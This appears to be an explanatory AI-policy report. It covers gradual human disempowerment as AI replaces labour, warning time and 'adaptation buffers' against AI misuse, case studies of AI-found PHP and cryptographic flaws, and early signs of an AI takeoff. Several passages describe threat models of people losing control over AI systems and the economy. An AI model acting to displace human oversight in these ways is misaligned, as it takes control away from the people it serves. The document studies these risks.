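People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. People have some direct influence through voting and consumer choice, but they also have leverage because workers can strike, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need customers with wages to spend. If AI does most of the work, people lose much of this leverage even if their formal rights stay the same.

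In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Suppose AI makes the economy ten times as large while workers' share falls from 60 to 6 percent. Workers as a group would earn as much as before, but their wages would pay for a much smaller share of what the economy produces, so companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

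Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people would lose influence over the economy's direction, though they might become richer through investments or government payments. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments have invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. A government that got most of its money from taxes on AI companies and most of its security from machines would have less reason to keep its citizens satisfied. The companies could also use their profits to lobby against laws that protect human jobs.

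This is different from power passing to a few rich owners, although both could happen. The owners might also lose control if AI systems made investment decisions too quickly for them to follow. An owner who insisted on reviewing every decision could lose business to one who didn't, so competition would push all owners to give up more control.

The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, a much stronger condition than AI being widely used. As long as important tasks still need people, those people have bargaining power. But rising wages wouldn't guarantee that this power will last. In a simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

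*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a substantial assumption, because workers and voters might resist while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies and countries would fear falling behind their competitors. They also admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

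How concentrated power becomes may depend on how quickly cheap AI replaces people. If it spreads over twenty years, voters will have several elections in which to change taxes, share ownership more widely or protect some kinds of work. If a takeoff comes first and robots follow soon after, people could lose most of their economic leverage between two elections.

### Last year's model and this year's

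Inequality can also grow because the best AI is getting more expensive to run, even as older capabilities get cheaper. Suppose the best model costs $100 a task today. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, an equally good model will cost about $8 next year. If the price of the best model triples, which is the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found, the new best model will cost $300. A clinic may need only the $8 model, but a law firm that uses it may lose cases to an opponent that pays $300.

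A buyer who keeps paying $100 a task will fall behind. If the frontier price rises *R*-fold a year and the fixed-performance price falls *F*-fold, the buyer's model falls further behind the best one each year by this many years:

ln(*R*) / (ln(*R*) + ln(*F*))

With an *R* of 3 and an *F* of 13, the buyer would fall 0.3 years further behind each year. After five years, they would be using a model as good as the best one from a year and a half earlier. At an 18-fold yearly rise, the top of the range, the lag after five years would be more than two and a half years. These rates probably can't last five years, but while they did, the buyer would fall behind even as the quality available for $100 improved.

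Even if everyone had the best model, some could afford to run far more copies. Suppose a ministry runs 10,000 copies of an open-weight model to monitor its citizens and publish propaganda, while a newspaper runs five copies to investigate the ministry. If AI becomes ten times cheaper and their budgets stay the same, the ministry can run 100,000 copies and the newspaper can run fifty. Fifty may be enough to uncover the surveillance, but the newspaper still can't answer everything the ministry publishes.

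## What does each order mean for warning time?

Warning time is the time between the first credible evidence of a danger and the point when it is too late to respond. Suppose an AI company finds in January that its newest model can break into hospital computers, and criminals get an equally capable model in October. The hospitals have nine months to prepare if the company tells them at once, but no time if they first learn of the danger from an attack.

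Warning time for misuse lasts until so many people have a capability that some of them will do harm with it. For a takeoff, it lasts until AI improves faster than developers, regulators and courts can respond, which could happen while only one company has the AI. Hospitals that fix their software are safer from hackers but no better prepared for a takeoff.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the best models gaining a capability and widely available models catching up. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner was responding to a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building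 safeguards into models.

Toner objects that any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. In that world, inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although bomb-makers need enriched uranium.

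She would still use some of the same tools for other purposes. Export controls on chips can limit how many countries build the largest computing clusters but can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

To lengthen the buffer, Toner proposes that developers delay the wide release of a dangerous capability by months or years, and that researchers get better at predicting it so that preparation starts earlier. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

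Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, set out what people could do with the time. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can respond at three points:

1. Avoidance: it makes staff names and addresses harder to find, so the criminal has fewer people to write to.
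2. Defence: it trains staff to spot such emails and limits who can open sensitive files, so fewer attempts succeed.
3. Remedy: it keeps some false documents among the real ones, so stolen files are less useful.

A buffer is long enough if, before the capability spreads, society can assess the risk, choose responses, carry them out and check whether they worked.

### A buffer in months

The hypothetical timeline below assumes that a developer keeps a new hacking capability to itself for three months, an open-weight model matches it three to seven months after release, and the capability's price falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year.

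| Date | What happens | Who can use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | An internal model can do it | The developer |
| April 2027 | The developer starts selling the model | Customers, within the developer's safeguards |
| July to November 2027 | An open-weight model matches it | Anyone who can get the hardware |
| March to September 2028 | The price has fallen tenfold | Attackers with small budgets too |

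Defenders who hear about the capability in January have six to ten months before anyone can download it, and those who hear in April have three to seven. In both cases, a software team that needs ten weeks to repair a flaw could finish in time, but a hospital that needs a year to replace its equipment would finish too late. The hospital would still finish before the price had fallen tenfold if it started in January, but it might not if it started in April.

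How much the last row matters depends on the harm. If one attacker could start a pandemic, the warning time ends when the first such attacker gets the capability, and a determined group may be willing to pay the higher price. The damage from fraud grows with the number of fraudsters, so defenders still gain a lot by finishing their defenses before the capability becomes cheap.

The buffer can also end early. Toner warns that someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Models can also leak. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request.

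### Ten weeks to repair PHP

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of what happened before the release.

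A developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem identified by an outside security audit. Nobody knew of a practical attack. Every proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a repair, so work stopped and restarted over months. The foundation calls this delay a "structural failure".

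On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme, reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The foundation made the repair its top security priority, and it was ready on 21 October, 71 days after the reports.

The secret didn't last quite that long. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that rumours then spread online and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Another security firm, Chainguard, published software containing the repair before it was generally available, so attackers could study what had changed. The foundation brought the release forward by one day,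 but no further because it was still packaging the repair.

The damage seems to have been limited at first. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) recorded attack attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in five days but found no mass exploitation, because no public version of the attack worked reliably on an ordinary PHP setup. CrowdSec sells protection against such attacks, and its count covers only its own network.

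A repair also protects only the people who install it. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never get one. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November PHP had to fix part of the October repair.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The dates are consistent with that, since the first known attack attempt came more than two months after the August reports. The AI audits gave the developers a head start, but it was a few days too short.

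### A warning without details

In the other case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

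The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. This takes far longer than repairing PHP, because organisations first have to find every device and program that uses the old methods. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026), and Google was aiming for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their systems in the first half of 2027.

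If a closed model able to find the same weaknesses went on sale in March 2027, an open-weight model might match it between June and October. If all four organizations kept to their schedules, the two companies would be ready by then, but Google and the federal government would not. This may be too pessimistic, since a mathematical weakness isn't necessarily a practical attack, and the companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from developing one.

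The warning has already come too late for some encrypted data, because new cryptography can't protect a message that someone has already copied. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later.

Secrecy made the warning harder to understand. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which Anthropic published a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, the NSA called for a faster switch to them, and officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Otto's article linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's published attack. Three days later, the companies said the secret weaknesses had nothing to do with that attack.

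Outsiders also can't calculate how much warning they got, because the companies won't say when they found the weaknesses. If they found them in September, defenders outside the small informed group lost about three months of warning.

### More practice or more time?

PHP's developers faced a capability that had already spread. Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz all reported related flaws within weeks, so attackers with similar tools could have found them too. The cryptographic weaknesses were found with models that hardly anyone could use, although two companies still made similar discoveries independently.

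A simple calculation shows why the number of capable groups matters. If *n* groups are searching and each has a probability *q* of finding a flaw in any month, the average time until one of them finds it is roughly

1 / (*n* × *q*) months

With a *q* of 1 percent, five groups would take about 20 months, and fifty groups would take about two. PHP's developers needed slightly more than two months. The formula assumes that the groups search independently. But groups using similar models may look in the same places and find the same flaw at about the same time.

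If AI becomes cheap first, defenders will have less time before each capability reaches attackers, but more practice. Organisations learn from public incidents which repairs take too long and who needs to be told, while attackers' tools are still fairly weak. The PHP Foundation has since changed its procedures so that its security team can decide by majority.

Cheap AI also produces false alarms. Since July 2026, PHP's security team has published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every published flaw. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes each decision.

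If capabilities take off first, the buffer against misuse could be longer. A developer might use its best system only internally, so criminals couldn't buy it and open-weight developers couldn't train their models to imitate it. Defenders would benefit only if the developer told them what was coming or used the system to protect them. They might also face several new dangers at once, and Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough in that case.

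Suppose a government needs six months to prepare for each new danger and can handle only one at a time. If a new danger appears every six months, the government keeps up. If AI progress becomes four times as fast and a new danger appears about every six weeks, eight will appear in a year and the government will have dealt with two. The warning time for each danger might have been enough if it were the only one, but for most of them it would run out before the government got to them.

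Toner's argument also doesn't cover the possibility of people losing control of AI. She thinks people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves. The important evidence about that danger would be inside a few companies, as it was when METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up but couldn't publish most of its reasons for that conclusion.

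### Do people act on warnings?

PHP's developers received two warnings about the same underlying problem. The first, in 2024, was theoretical and led to months of indecision. When the second arrived in August 2026 with a working attack, people soon began to work on the problem full time, eventually through weekends. The foundation says this would have been impossible without its funding, so proof of the danger was probably not the only reason for the faster response.

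Bernardi and colleagues give other reasons why people who know about a risk may still not act. The people who understand it may not be the ones who can fix it, institutions may lack money or expertise, and countries may fail to coordinate. Measures against smoking took decades to introduce after its harms were widely understood.

Governments have sometimes acted early. Bernardi and colleagues mention that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to protect infrastructure before AI that finds software flaws was widespread. Regulation has been slower. The EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release drew attention to the gap in its draft AI Act. At the recent pace, the time horizon of the best models doubles about 11 times in four years.

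Those best able to respond to the cryptographic warning did so quickly. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, jointly urged organisations to switch. But a security executive whom Otto quotes expects organisations without enough money or staff, including some that run critical infrastructure, to struggle most. Power companies and hospitals might therefore need years longer than Google to act on the same warning.

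People can also respond too strongly. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline over the PHP flaws, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. It's hard to tell, because the lack of mass attacks could mean either that the danger was small or that the precautions worked. If people decide it was a false alarm, they may respond more slowly next time.

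A warning of a takeoff would probably be harder to act on than either of these. Calif could demonstrate its attack on a test server, but nobody can demonstrate a takeoff before it happens, and there is no standard fix for one. A developer that slowed down would lose its lead, so it would have a strong reason to wait for better evidence.

### Four early signs

Four measurements could help show which order is more likely while there is still time to prepare.

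| Measurement | Sign that AI is becoming cheap first | Sign that a takeoff is coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-performance price | Keeps falling, including for long agent tasks | Stops falling or rises as developers keep chips for research |
| Share of computing power that developers use for internal research | Steady or falling | Rising quickly |
| Lag of open-weight models | A few months or less | Growing |
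| Growth in time horizons | Doubling about every 131 days or more slowly | Doubling much faster |

Each of these can mislead. For example, the lag of open-weight models is measured only against closed models that the public can use. If the leading developers stopped releasing their best models, an open-weight model would eventually overtake the best closed model available to the public, and the measured lag would fall to zero even as the real lag grew.

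Time horizons would show a takeoff most directly, but perhaps not soon enough. If the doubling time halved from 131 to about 65 days, the best models would be only 1.4 doublings ahead of the old trend after six months. By comparison, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon spanned 3.6 doublings. Results from several models would narrow the uncertainty, but much of the warning time might have passed before the change was clear.

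Prices are easier to follow, but they can rise for more than one reason. Customers may want more AI than the available chips can supply, or a developer may be moving chips into its own research. The share of computing power used for research would help distinguish the two, but only the developers know it precisely.

A developer could shift chips from serving customers to research without affecting its customers. Suppose it has a million chips and raises the share for research from 40 to 70 percent. The number serving customers falls from 600,000 to 300,000. If better software makes each chip twice as productive over the same period, customers get as much work done as before, and the shift doesn't show up in prices or waiting times. To detect it, a regulator would have to require the developer to report how it divides its chips.
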